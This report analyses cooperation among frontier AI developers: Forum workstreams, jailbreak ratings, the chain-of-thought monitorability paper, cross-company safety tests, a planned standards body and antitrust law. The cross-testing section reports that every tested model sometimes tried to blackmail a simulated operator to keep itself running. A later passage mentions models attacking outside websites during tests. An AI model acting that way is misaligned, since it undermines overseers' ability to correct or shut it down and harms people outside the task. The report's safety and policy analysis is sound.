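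The Forum's four workstreams cover biology, cyber threats, the security of AI systems themselves, and safety frameworks. Experts from the member companies meet and write down what they regard as good practice. A March 2025 brief sorts the results of biological safety tests into those that developers should publish, those they should share only with trusted experts, and those they should keep to themselves. Another brief describes an emerging consensus on how capable a model must be in biology before it needs further assessment or stronger safeguards. These documents are a mild form of common standard, since members face no penalty for ignoring them.

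A newer joint effort deals with jailbreaks that help people carry out cyberattacks. Until now, two companies could disagree about how serious the same jailbreak was. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* proposes scoring each jailbreak on four things: how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that anyone can copy and that makes a model write working attack code would score high on all four, and a company would fix it before one that yields only textbook material. The Forum plans to check whether different assessors rate the same jailbreak similarly, which is the right test for such a scale. It is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

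None of the four workstreams deals with interpretability.

### Where the fund's money went

The Forum comes closest to paying for shared research through the AI Safety Fund. The four founders announced the fund with more than $10 million in October 2023, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. Some of the money came from philanthropists, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The total has since reached $12 million.

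| Round | Recipients | Amount | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | $4 million | Biosafety tests, dangerous capabilities, deceptive AI behaviour |
| Second, November 2025 | 11 | Over $5.2 million | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, evaluation of AI agents, synthetic content |

The two rounds total about $9.2 million, or $400,000 per recipient. The Forum's director puts the amount allocated at more than $10 million, perhaps because he counts commitments outside the two rounds. The organisation that first ran the fund closed in 2025, and the Forum took over. It is reserving the remaining money for narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks, and the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page gives no date for a third round.

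One grant recipient, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, built a test of how well a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. It has 322 questions, many with original photographs and micrographs, and developers, regulators and academics can use it. Another recipient, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats but was holding them back for a review of whether they were too dangerous to release.

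Interpretability got little of this money, if any. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the second-round projects by title, and no title mentions interpretability. The closest is Apollo Research's project on "black box" monitors for scheming by AI agents, which by definition observe an agent's behavior and not its internals. A few other projects might use internal methods that their titles don't mention, and some of the first round's work on deception may have used them too. Even on a generous reading, interpretability received only part of $4 million.

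The Forum's fund was also small by its sponsors' standards. OpenAI, one of the Forum's four founding companies, has put £5.6 million into a £27 million pool for alignment research run by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. That is more than half the size of the Forum's fund.

### Warnings among members

In March 2025, after about a year of work by their experts and lawyers, all the Forum's members signed an agreement on sharing information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three kinds:

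- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data
- threats, such as groups trying to steal or manipulate a model
- capabilities that could do large-scale harm, for example in weapons development, cyberattacks or acting autonomously

Only members receive the information, which makes it a club good. Restricting access is easier to justify here than for a research method. If the Forum published a collection of jailbreaks, attackers could use it at once, while a developer might need weeks to fix the vulnerabilities.

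The agreement sets out legal protections and procedures for companies that choose to share, but it doesn't oblige signatories to report anything. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols, and had used the channel to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve both harmless and harmful ends. It doesn't break down contributions by company, so all six could be sharing freely, or two could be supplying nearly everything.

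Chris Meserole, the Forum's director, told a congressional subcommittee that all six members were still party to the agreement, and advised lawmakers to build on existing channels before creating new ones (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The Forum intends to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. Wider sharing matters because an attacker whose jailbreak stops working on six companies' models can move to a seventh company's.

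A developer could use this channel to share a warning that came from interpretability. If it learned from a model's internals that the model was hiding a dangerous ability, the third category would cover that ability. The method used to find it fits none of the three categories, although the mention of safety protocols suggests that members sometimes share more than warnings.

### A plea to keep reasoning readable

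The next joint effort was *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper that researchers published in July 2025 without a formal agreement between their employers. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led the group of about 40 people, which included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Because current models often need this text to solve hard problems, someone who reads it can sometimes catch a plan to cheat or deceive before the model acts on it.

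Korbak, Balesni and their co-authors called this opportunity fragile. Heavy training on results alone might make a model's written reasoning drift away from readable language. Training a model to produce reasoning that looks good might teach it to leave the bad parts out, and new designs might let models reason without words. They therefore asked developers to create standard measures of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the scores when they release a model, and consider the scores when deciding how to train a model and whether to deploy it. For example, if a change in training made the reasoning harder to read, a developer might go back to an earlier version.

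The first request got a fairly quick response. By the end of 2025 OpenAI had published a set of 13 evaluations and found that models that reasoned longer were generally easier to monitor. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a two-part measure of whether a reader can follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. This was good work, but the companies had produced two separate measures instead of the standard one requested.

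The companies would have to sacrifice more to meet the third request, and their record on it is worse. By late 2026 such monitoring was getting harder with both OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models. Neither company had promised to give up a more capable model for a more readable one, and a company that did so alone would risk falling behind. The paper pooled expertise from rival companies, but its main request was for a common standard.

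Reading what a model writes about its reasoning is not interpretability in the strict sense, because it requires no access to the model's internal activity. The text can leave out what drove the answer, and if it stopped being informative, interpretability would have to replace this method.

### Testing each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models, and both published the results at the end of August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its usual external safeguards so that the other could see more of how the models themselves behaved.

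OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions designed to make them invent facts. OpenAI's own o3 and o4-mini declined far less often but made more false statements. Which behavior is preferable depends on the user, since a model can avoid all mistakes by refusing every question. OpenAI also found the Claude models somewhat easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini.

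Anthropic found that OpenAI's ordinary chat models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were too willing to help simulated users with things like drug synthesis and bioweapons. But it judged o3 to be aligned about as well as its own models or better, a judgment that is more convincing from a competitor than it would be from OpenAI. Every model from both companies at least sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator to keep itself running when given a strong motive and an obvious opportunity.

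The comparison between companies is weaker than the individual findings. Each company had built its tests while working on its own models, so it knew how they tended to behave and may have trained them, deliberately or not, on similar situations. Anthropic warned against reading its results as an exact comparison. The models were also on sale before the tests, so any flaws found had already reached customers. All the tests were behavioural, meaning that testers sent in text and read the replies, and neither company examined any features inside the other's models.

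Even so, the exercise is one of the best examples of pooled research on this list. Each company brought tests that the other had not designed its models to pass. Both published unwelcome results about themselves, though the exercise did not oblige either company to repeat it.

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two companies had negotiated earlier that year and nearly reached an agreement. According to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the contract would have been legally binding. Each company would have searched the other's commercial models for vulnerabilities and dangers through the ordinary paid interface, and promised not to keep the other's data. The deal would have excluded unreleased models.

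Ehsan (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the deal reached the contracts stage before the companies quietly dropped it. The Chinese headline describes talks still in progress, but the article itself places them earlier in the year, so Ehsan's account fits better. The Information wrote that OpenAI might revive the idea while it rethought its safety strategy.

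The proposed terms were modest. Any paying customer can already query these models, and the contract would mainly have added permission to attack them and a duty to keep the results safe. If two companies that had already done this once could not agree on those terms, a deal that gave access to unreleased models, or to the internals of any model, would presumably be much harder to reach.

### A standards body of their own

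Amodei's call to pace the frontier, in an essay published on 12 September 2026, made cooperation between the companies a public issue. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already in private talks about such a body when the essay appeared. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In July he proposed an American organisation, paid for mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release.

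On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported. He didn't think they needed an antitrust waiver, though Amodei had asked for one.

By 24 September the plan had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors.

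The new body is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, but it is weaker than FINRA. American law requires most brokers to belong to FINRA, so they can't leave over a rule they dislike. FINRA can fine them or expel them from the business, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The AI companies have copied the idea of an industry writing its own rules, but they haven't said what would happen to a company that broke one.

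According to a Chinese-language summary of the same reporting (李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*), the White House had first drafted an executive order for a joint public-private regulator. The plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

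In late September, the working group was still discussing who might lead the authority. Possible leaders included former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who ran White House science policy under President Biden, but nobody had yet approached some of the people on the group's list. The group also had not decided whether the authority would test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubted that the center had the resources to keep up.

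The authority would produce common standards, and research only as a by-product. The tests could include interpretability if developers had to show, before release, what they had found by examining a model's internals. That would first require a measure of what counts as a pass, and none exists yet.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and representatives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. An order Trump signed the same day made "super intelligence" the federal government's official term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, and the two opponents of the earlier plan, Zuckerberg and Huang. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Forum, did not sign.

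The companies agreed that anyone who trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it breaks into systems it shouldn't.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
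4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the fixes happen.

If a model attacks an outside website during a test, the first layer should detect it. If it doesn't, the second and third should reveal why, and the fourth should prevent managers from hiding the reason. Such incidents had already happened at three of the signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which probably explains why the accord covers them explicitly.

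The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Nobody has explained how these meetings would relate to the standards authority that three of the same companies were setting up.

The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. According to its text, turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled.

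The accord covers companies that had disagreed openly about whether the danger was real, which is an achievement, but the standard it sets is loose. As reported, it doesn't distinguish between a company that satisfies the first layer with a few automated behavioural tests and one that uses something like Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview's features. It also sets no limit on the pace of development. Basu sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

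### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies have since taken specific action only on the third layer. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

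OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. These powers are ordinary in commercial contracts, but a company could also use them to try to delay an awkward finding until after a product launch. The reports will show how much OpenAI uses these powers.

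OpenAI and Anthropic have each made agreements with outsiders but have promised each other nothing, so this is not strictly a joint effort. The arrangement still changes their relations, because METR now works inside both. If its staff confirm that one company is keeping a promise, the other has better evidence than its rival's word. METR's access could also help with any future agreement on speed, as Fudenberg and Koh suggested. For now the evaluators check compliance with standards, and the companies have not agreed on a speed.

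The arrangement could also help interpretability research, since Goodfire and Transluce specialise in it. What the rest of the field learns will depend on the agreed scope and the redactions. A general finding, such as that one kind of detector fails on very large models, could be left unredacted without exposing any secrets.

### How much of this is shared research?

| Case | What the companies shared or agreed | What bound them | Kind |
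|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | About $9.2 million in grants, partly from philanthropists | Nothing after the money was given | Pooled research |
| Forum briefs and jailbreak ratings | Recommended practices | Nothing | Common standards |
| Forum information sharing | Jailbreaks, threats, dangerous capabilities | A signed agreement, under which sharing is voluntary | Pooled research, loosely |
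| Chain-of-thought paper | Joint recommendations by researchers | Nothing | Pooled research that asks for common standards |
| OpenAI–Anthropic tests, 2025 | Results on six released models | Nothing after publication | Pooled research |
| Stress-testing deal, 2026 | Nothing, as the companies never concluded it | Would have been a contract | Pooled research |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | A plan | Enforcement powers not yet described | Common standards |
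| White House accord | Four layers of control | A moral commitment | Common standards |
| Embedded evaluators | Access for outsiders | Separate agreements with the evaluators | Common standards |

Five of the nine count as pooled research if the term is read generously, but one of those never went ahead and another consists largely of warnings that only members see. The trend is also away from research. The completed research projects date from 2025 or earlier, and the work from autumn 2026 produced standards or plans for them.

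No two developers have agreed to limit the pace of AI development, though several leaders have said they favour slowing down. Musk and Hassabis supported Amodei's essay, and Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI would slow down. Anthropic later postponed a training run. Each of these was one company's decision or one person's opinion.

Nothing in the table is mainly about interpretability. The best example of rivals pooling interpretability work is still the circuit-tracing collaboration of 2025. It had no contract or dedicated fund, but only two frontier developers took part.

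A fairly innocent explanation is that companies need formal arrangements to share what they can't publish, and they can publish most interpretability methods. A researcher at OpenAI who wants to use Anthropic's tracing code can download it without asking a lawyer. The details of biological and cyber threats are dangerous in themselves, so it makes sense that the Forum started with those.

But the explanation doesn't cover verification, the part of interpretability that most needs an agreement. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can check what the other reports about its models' internals. Under a mutual agreement, each company could send its detectors to the other, which would run them on its own model and return only the scores, so neither would have to share its weights. The detectors would need retraining for the other company's model, and the companies would have to trust each other to run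 them honestly or have an embedded evaluator watch. None of the arrangements so far provides for anything like this.

### Who writes the rules

On 13 September 2026, a day after Amodei's essay, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, but his objection, as quoted in The Straits Times, was about "who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

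Rules can favour large companies even when nobody intends it. Suppose certification costs $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, and 5% for one that earns $100 million. A company that already runs the required tests pays almost nothing extra, and companies that write a standard tend to describe what they already do.

The plans for the standards authority give Gomez's complaint some support. According to 李, the working group doesn't expect to cover Meta or most developers of open models in the first round of assessments, but could do so later if their models become capable enough. The authority would decide what counts as capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that these developers will have no part in writing standards that later apply to them. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was more dismissive, saying that companies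 and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new organisation.

Lehane's defence was that competitors have often helped one another on safety, and he gave the airlines as an example. This is a good answer to anyone who finds it sinister that rivals talk at all, but not to Gomez, who was asking about the companies that aren't taking part. A better reply is that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first sought a body with federal oversight, which would have limited their own control, and that an exemption for less capable models spares small companies the expense. Both points are true, but Cohere would still have no vote. Giving smaller developers seats on the body that sets the threshold would do more to address Gomez's objection, as would requiring the authority to publish its tests.

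The charge is much weaker against pooled research, as long as the results are public. Cohere can use SecureBio's virology test or Anthropic's tracing code on the same terms as Google. It can't see the jailbreaks that Forum members exchange, and the obvious remedy is the Forum's plan to admit other developers.

Interpretability researchers outside the companies depend on open weights, which a company can't recall once people have downloaded them. A standard that required developers to be able to withdraw or patch a model after release would therefore be easy for closed developers to meet but impossible for open ones. Such a standard might be justified for the most dangerous models, but it would leave independent researchers with only small or old models to study unless closed developers gave them access to newer ones.

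## Does competition law stand in the way?

Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) also applies to rules that shut out smaller developers. The largest companies have a different worry about it. Because they compete with each other, an agreement between them could lead to a lawsuit. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that this possibility may deter them even from projects that courts would allow. Whether their fear is justified depends on what they want to do together.

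### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts strike down only unreasonable restraints. A few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are illegal per se, which means that the court won't consider any justification once a plaintiff has proved the agreement. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against benefits such as cheaper or better products.

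Under the rule of reason, a company can argue that an agreement gave customers a better product, but probably not that competition in its industry is too dangerous. An engineers' association once banned its members from bidding competitively, arguing that price competition would endanger the public. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, notes that the Supreme Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy" of the Act.

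Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a developer that decides by itself to publish a tool or delay a model does not violate it, even if it hopes its rivals will follow. Plaintiffs who prove an illegal agreement can recover three times their losses. Customers can sue as a class, and state attorneys general can sue even when the federal government chooses not to.

### Special treatment for joint research

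Congress softened these rules for research in the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, whose supporters argued that the threat of lawsuits was holding back American technology. Under the Act, courts must judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing a written agreement, anyone who later sues over the notified work can recover only actual losses. Congress extended the Act to joint production in 1993 and to standards organisations in 2004. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that the Act covers theoretical analysis, experiments and the exchange of research information, but not agreements to restrict output. Pooled interpretability research fits that description well.

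The limit on damages matters more than it may seem. Suppose that a joint safety project is worth $5 million to a company, and that its lawyers see a 1% chance of losing a suit over $200 million of losses. The expected cost is

without notice: 0.01 × 3 × $200 million = $6 million

with notice: 0.01 × $200 million = $2 million

The company should refuse in the first case and join in the second. Small legal risks are especially likely to deter safety research, because the partners bear the whole risk while much of the benefit goes to outsiders.

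Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) points out that fast-moving researchers often have no formal contract to notify regulators about. The circuit-tracing collaboration of 2025 had none. A court would probably still apply the rule of reason to such work, but the partners would not get the limit on damages that comes with notification.

Until December 2024, companies could also consult federal guidelines, issued in 2000, on collaborations among competitors. These included "safety zones", types of collaboration that the agencies would normally not challenge. One covered joint research if at least three independent groups outside the collaboration had the means and the incentive to do similar work. A joint interpretability project between Anthropic and Google DeepMind might have qualified, since OpenAI, Goodfire and Transluce all work on interpretability.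 But an official could have objected that Goodfire and Transluce mostly can't study the newest closed models.

The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew the guidelines because they considered them out of date. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, dissented. He later said the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark", as Berger reports in *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input for Guidance on Business Collaborations*. In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on a replacement, and they later extended the deadline to 21 May (Department of Justice, *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment*, 2026). By August they had issued no guidance on AI security. The withdrawal left company lawyers with less to rely on when advising that a collaboration was legal, though it didn't make any collaboration illegal.

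European Union law is more explicit. The EU treaties forbid agreements that restrict competition, but Regulation 2023/1066 automatically exempts many joint research and development agreements. For an agreement to qualify, all partners must have access to the results, and if they compete, their combined market share must not exceed 25%. An agreement to limit output generally loses the exemption. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might together exceed 25% in some markets, and their agreement would then need an individual assessment, which it could still pass.

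### Four ways of working together

| What the companies do | Likely treatment in an American court | What would add risk |
|---|---|---|
| One publishes an interpretability tool | No agreement, so Section 1 doesn't apply | A side deal not to improve on it |
| Members share unpublished safety findings | Rule of reason | Details of prices, costs or launch plans |
| Several agree on minimum tests before release | Usually the rule of reason | Tests that keep competitors out, or a joint refusal to release |
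| Several agree to slow training | Possibly illegal per se | Firm commitments and penalties |

Publishing a tool with a rival involves an agreement, but it gives everyone more research to use. The agreement would become legally risky if the partners also promised not to outdo each other. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had used a joint research programme on pollution controls to avoid competing on cleaner cars. The companies settled without admitting this. Two AI developers that pooled their work on deception detectors could avoid the same accusation by leaving each other free to build better detectors.

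The competition-law risk of sharing unpublished findings depends mostly on their content. One developer might tell another that a fixed probe fails when a model is trained against it, which is a scientific finding. If it adds that its next model failed a deception test and will therefore launch in June instead of March, the rival also learns how long it will have the market to itself. A company can usually remove such commercial information before sharing its findings, but someone has to check that it has.

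Antitrust law has posed a harder problem for the Frontier Model Forum over distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's to copy its abilities. To identify distillation, several companies have to compare suspicious accounts. Meserole, the Forum's director, testified that members "had to take a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss how to identify it. They had not discussed how to counter it. Discussing identification first makes legal sense, because comparing warning signs is an exchange of information, while agreeing which customers to cut off could look like a boycott.

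Minimum tests are a kind of industry standard, and competitors have abused standards before. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential electrical code. Eight years later the Supreme Court ruled that this vote was not immune from antitrust law. Gomez's complaint about a "cartel" of American labs describes a similar danger. Letting outsiders vote and publishing the evidence for each test would help. Each company should also decide for itself what to do with a bad result, because an agreement not to release any model that fails a deception test carries much more antitrust risk than an agreement to run the test and publish the score.

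The 2004 extension of the research act may help less than it appears to, because it protects open and balanced standards organisations but not the companies that take part in them. To qualify, the standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have to be open and balanced, and a body designed by three market leaders might not be.

An agreement to slow training is the riskiest of the four because it limits what competitors produce. In a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court said courts ordinarily condemn such limits without further inquiry. It made an exception for the colleges because a sports league can't exist without common rules, but it still struck down their restrictions. AI developers would struggle to claim the exception, since they already sell models without a pact.

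Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that shows how much depends on the design:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and the other developers are told.
3. The others pause work on similar models.
4. Work resumes once the danger meets agreed safety limits.

If every company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the scheme is still defensible, although one company's failure stops another's work. A formal pact between the companies carries the most legal risk. The commitments, inspections and penalties that would keep the companies to a pause are also the best evidence that they agreed to restrict output. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing works only if each firm can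 quickly find out when the other is racing, so a legally safer design may also be less stable.

Felstead thinks a court might treat a monitored pause more leniently because AI disasters would mostly hurt people who were never the companies' customers. But he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years testing this in court. The problem would largely disappear if a law required every developer to stop at a certain danger level, because the companies would then be obeying the law rather than conspiring.

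### The waiver and the answers to it

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that the government didn't need to join the companies' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law, and Lehane agreed. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Altman was talking about giving the public confidence in the companies' safety, which they can partly do through tests and disclosure, while Amodei also wanted limits on the rate of progress, where the legal risk is far greater. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller also argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests.

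Felstead proposes several remedies. Congress could amend the research act to allow output restrictions that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and are subject to review, or it could write a new exemption for sharing information about AI risks. The agencies could reissue their guidelines with safe harbours for safety research. Companies could also ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which officials state how they would treat a particular plan.

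Most of the specialists who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred the milder remedies. Of the seven answers it quotes, only one was open to an exemption. Several wanted guidance, and one asked for "prompt (!)" replies from the agencies. Another respondent preferred to regulate developers in advance, arguing that they had shown they lacked the incentives to protect the public. One respondent argued that if officials may excuse a loss of competition because an agreement makes people safer, they will soon be asked to do the same for every other social goal. This is a strong argument against letting courts balance safety against competition, but it has less force against publishing tools, because publishing them doesn't reduce competition.

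Officials have been less friendly to the companies. Ferguson doubted that they were sincere in asking for both regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leaders from new competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

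In July 2026, U.S. Senators Schiff and Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. It would protect companies from antitrust liability when they exchange information or assistance about listed risks, including AI that evades monitoring or control. "Assistance" covers software, data and staff, so Anthropic could lend engineers to OpenAI to repair a deception detector. The bill would also protect agreements to delay training or release if the companies first notified the Justice Department in writing. The companies would have to prove good faith, and the government could still ask a court to stop them if their plan was likely to increase the listed risks overall.

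The bill has two weaknesses. It protects only actions taken exclusively for security, though an insubstantial part may serve other purposes. A warning about a dangerous model would easily qualify, but basic interpretability research might not, because Anthropic also hopes to sell products based on it. The bill would also keep notices of agreed delays secret. Customers might never learn that the companies had agreed to slow down, nor might smaller developers who suspected a cartel. Publishing a summary of each notice, without the dangerous details, would answer some of Gomez's concerns.

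Its prospects look poor. In September, Claims Journal said any AI proposal had a slim chance of passing by the end of 2026. Senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

### The subscribers' suit

Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in Northern California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed to slow development, which they argue makes a subscription worth less. They say this happened mainly on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals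 within hours, and they also cite the July letter by employees of several developers.

The plaintiffs' main difficulty is proving an agreement. Since 2007, the Supreme Court has required such a complaint to allege facts that suggest one, and it is not enough that companies acted alike. Saying that everyone should slow down is different from agreeing on how much, and no two developers are known to have set a common limit. Still, four rivals publicly supported the same plan on the same day, which is more evidence than most plaintiffs have at the start. The case was apparently still pending in early December 2026, with no reported ruling.

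The plaintiffs' complaint is about pace, and a victory would do little to stop anyone from publishing research. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption. The suit does expose a weakness in Amodei's request. The Justice Department can promise not to sue, but it can't make that promise for private customers or the states. Only Congress could give the companies the protection they seem to want.

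Just Security makes the same case for a law, based on what happened with cybersecurity. In 2014 the agencies found that lawyers were advising companies not to share information about threats, and announced that antitrust law was no obstacle to legitimate sharing. Companies remained uncertain, so Congress passed an explicit exemption the next year. The exemption may not have changed much about what was legal, but it made the law clearer.

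### What the law has stopped

Nobody appears to have publicly identified an interpretability project that a company dropped on legal advice. The strongest evidence of deterrence is Meserole's testimony about distillation, which concerns security and the treatment of customers. Just Security says that employees of leading developers often blame their lawyers in off-the-record discussions. The claim is plausible but anonymous, and the article's writers had advised the sponsors of the Schiff–Banks bill.

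OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators was "potentially" the reason. The International Center for Law & Economics then cited his suggestion in its comments to the agencies, but neither document offers evidence from the companies. The companies may instead have wanted to protect their secrets. The deal they nearly reached in 2026 got as far as a contract, so their lawyers evidently hadn't ruled out joint testing.

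A lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist. Legal advice is confidential, and a researcher who expects a long review may never propose the project. As the International Center for Law & Economics argues, the harm from uncertainty comes mostly from collaborations that never happen. A small startup would struggle to put in the year of work that went into the Forum's information-sharing agreement.

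Existing competition law didn't prevent the circuit-tracing collaboration, the sharing of dictionaries on Neuronpedia or the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models. The law is a serious obstacle to an agreement on the pace of AI development and a moderate one to common standards, depending on who writes them and whether they restrict releases. It is hardly an obstacle to published interpretability research, and a company that cites antitrust law as its reason for keeping its methods secret is probably protecting a commercial lead.

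Unpublished work on unreleased models is the main exception. If OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to run each other's detectors and return only the scores, they would have a good legal argument but little official guidance to support it. They could submit that plan, without launch dates or product details, to the Justice Department for a business review. According to Just Security, such reviews often take months, which is too slow for an urgent threat but tolerable for a research programme meant to last years.

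## Who could fund the shared work, and what do other industries show?

Competition law largely allows developers to share interpretability research, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to fund it. Some of the work, such as maintaining free tools or checking whether one company's finding holds for another's models, would help every developer but wouldn't be worth its full cost to any one of them. Governments, charities and the companies already fund a little of this work. Several approaches could fund more, and they differ mainly in whether they change how companies spend their own money.

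### Grants, tax credits and prizes

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that the American government name interpretability a strategic priority in its national AI research plan, so that agencies such as the National Science Foundation would ask Congress for money. The agencies could spend it on grants, prizes, tax credits or advance promises to buy interpretability tools. The memo doesn't suggest an amount.

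A tax credit affects a company quite differently from a grant to somebody else. In the four-firm example, a small gift of research only replaced work that the firms would have paid for themselves, but a tax credit makes every further unit cheaper for them. If the government refunds a share *s* of each unit's cost of 1, the firms continue until

5/√X = 1 − *s*

The firms need a 75% refund to reach 400 units, the best total for the four of them, and an 87.5% refund to reach 1,600 units, the best total for everyone, including outsiders.

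At such rates, companies would be tempted to relabel ordinary debugging as interpretability, and officials would struggle to tell the difference. Companies would also get the same credit for secret research as for published research unless the law required publication. Grants to universities mostly avoid both problems, and they displace little company research if they fund work that companies wouldn't otherwise do.

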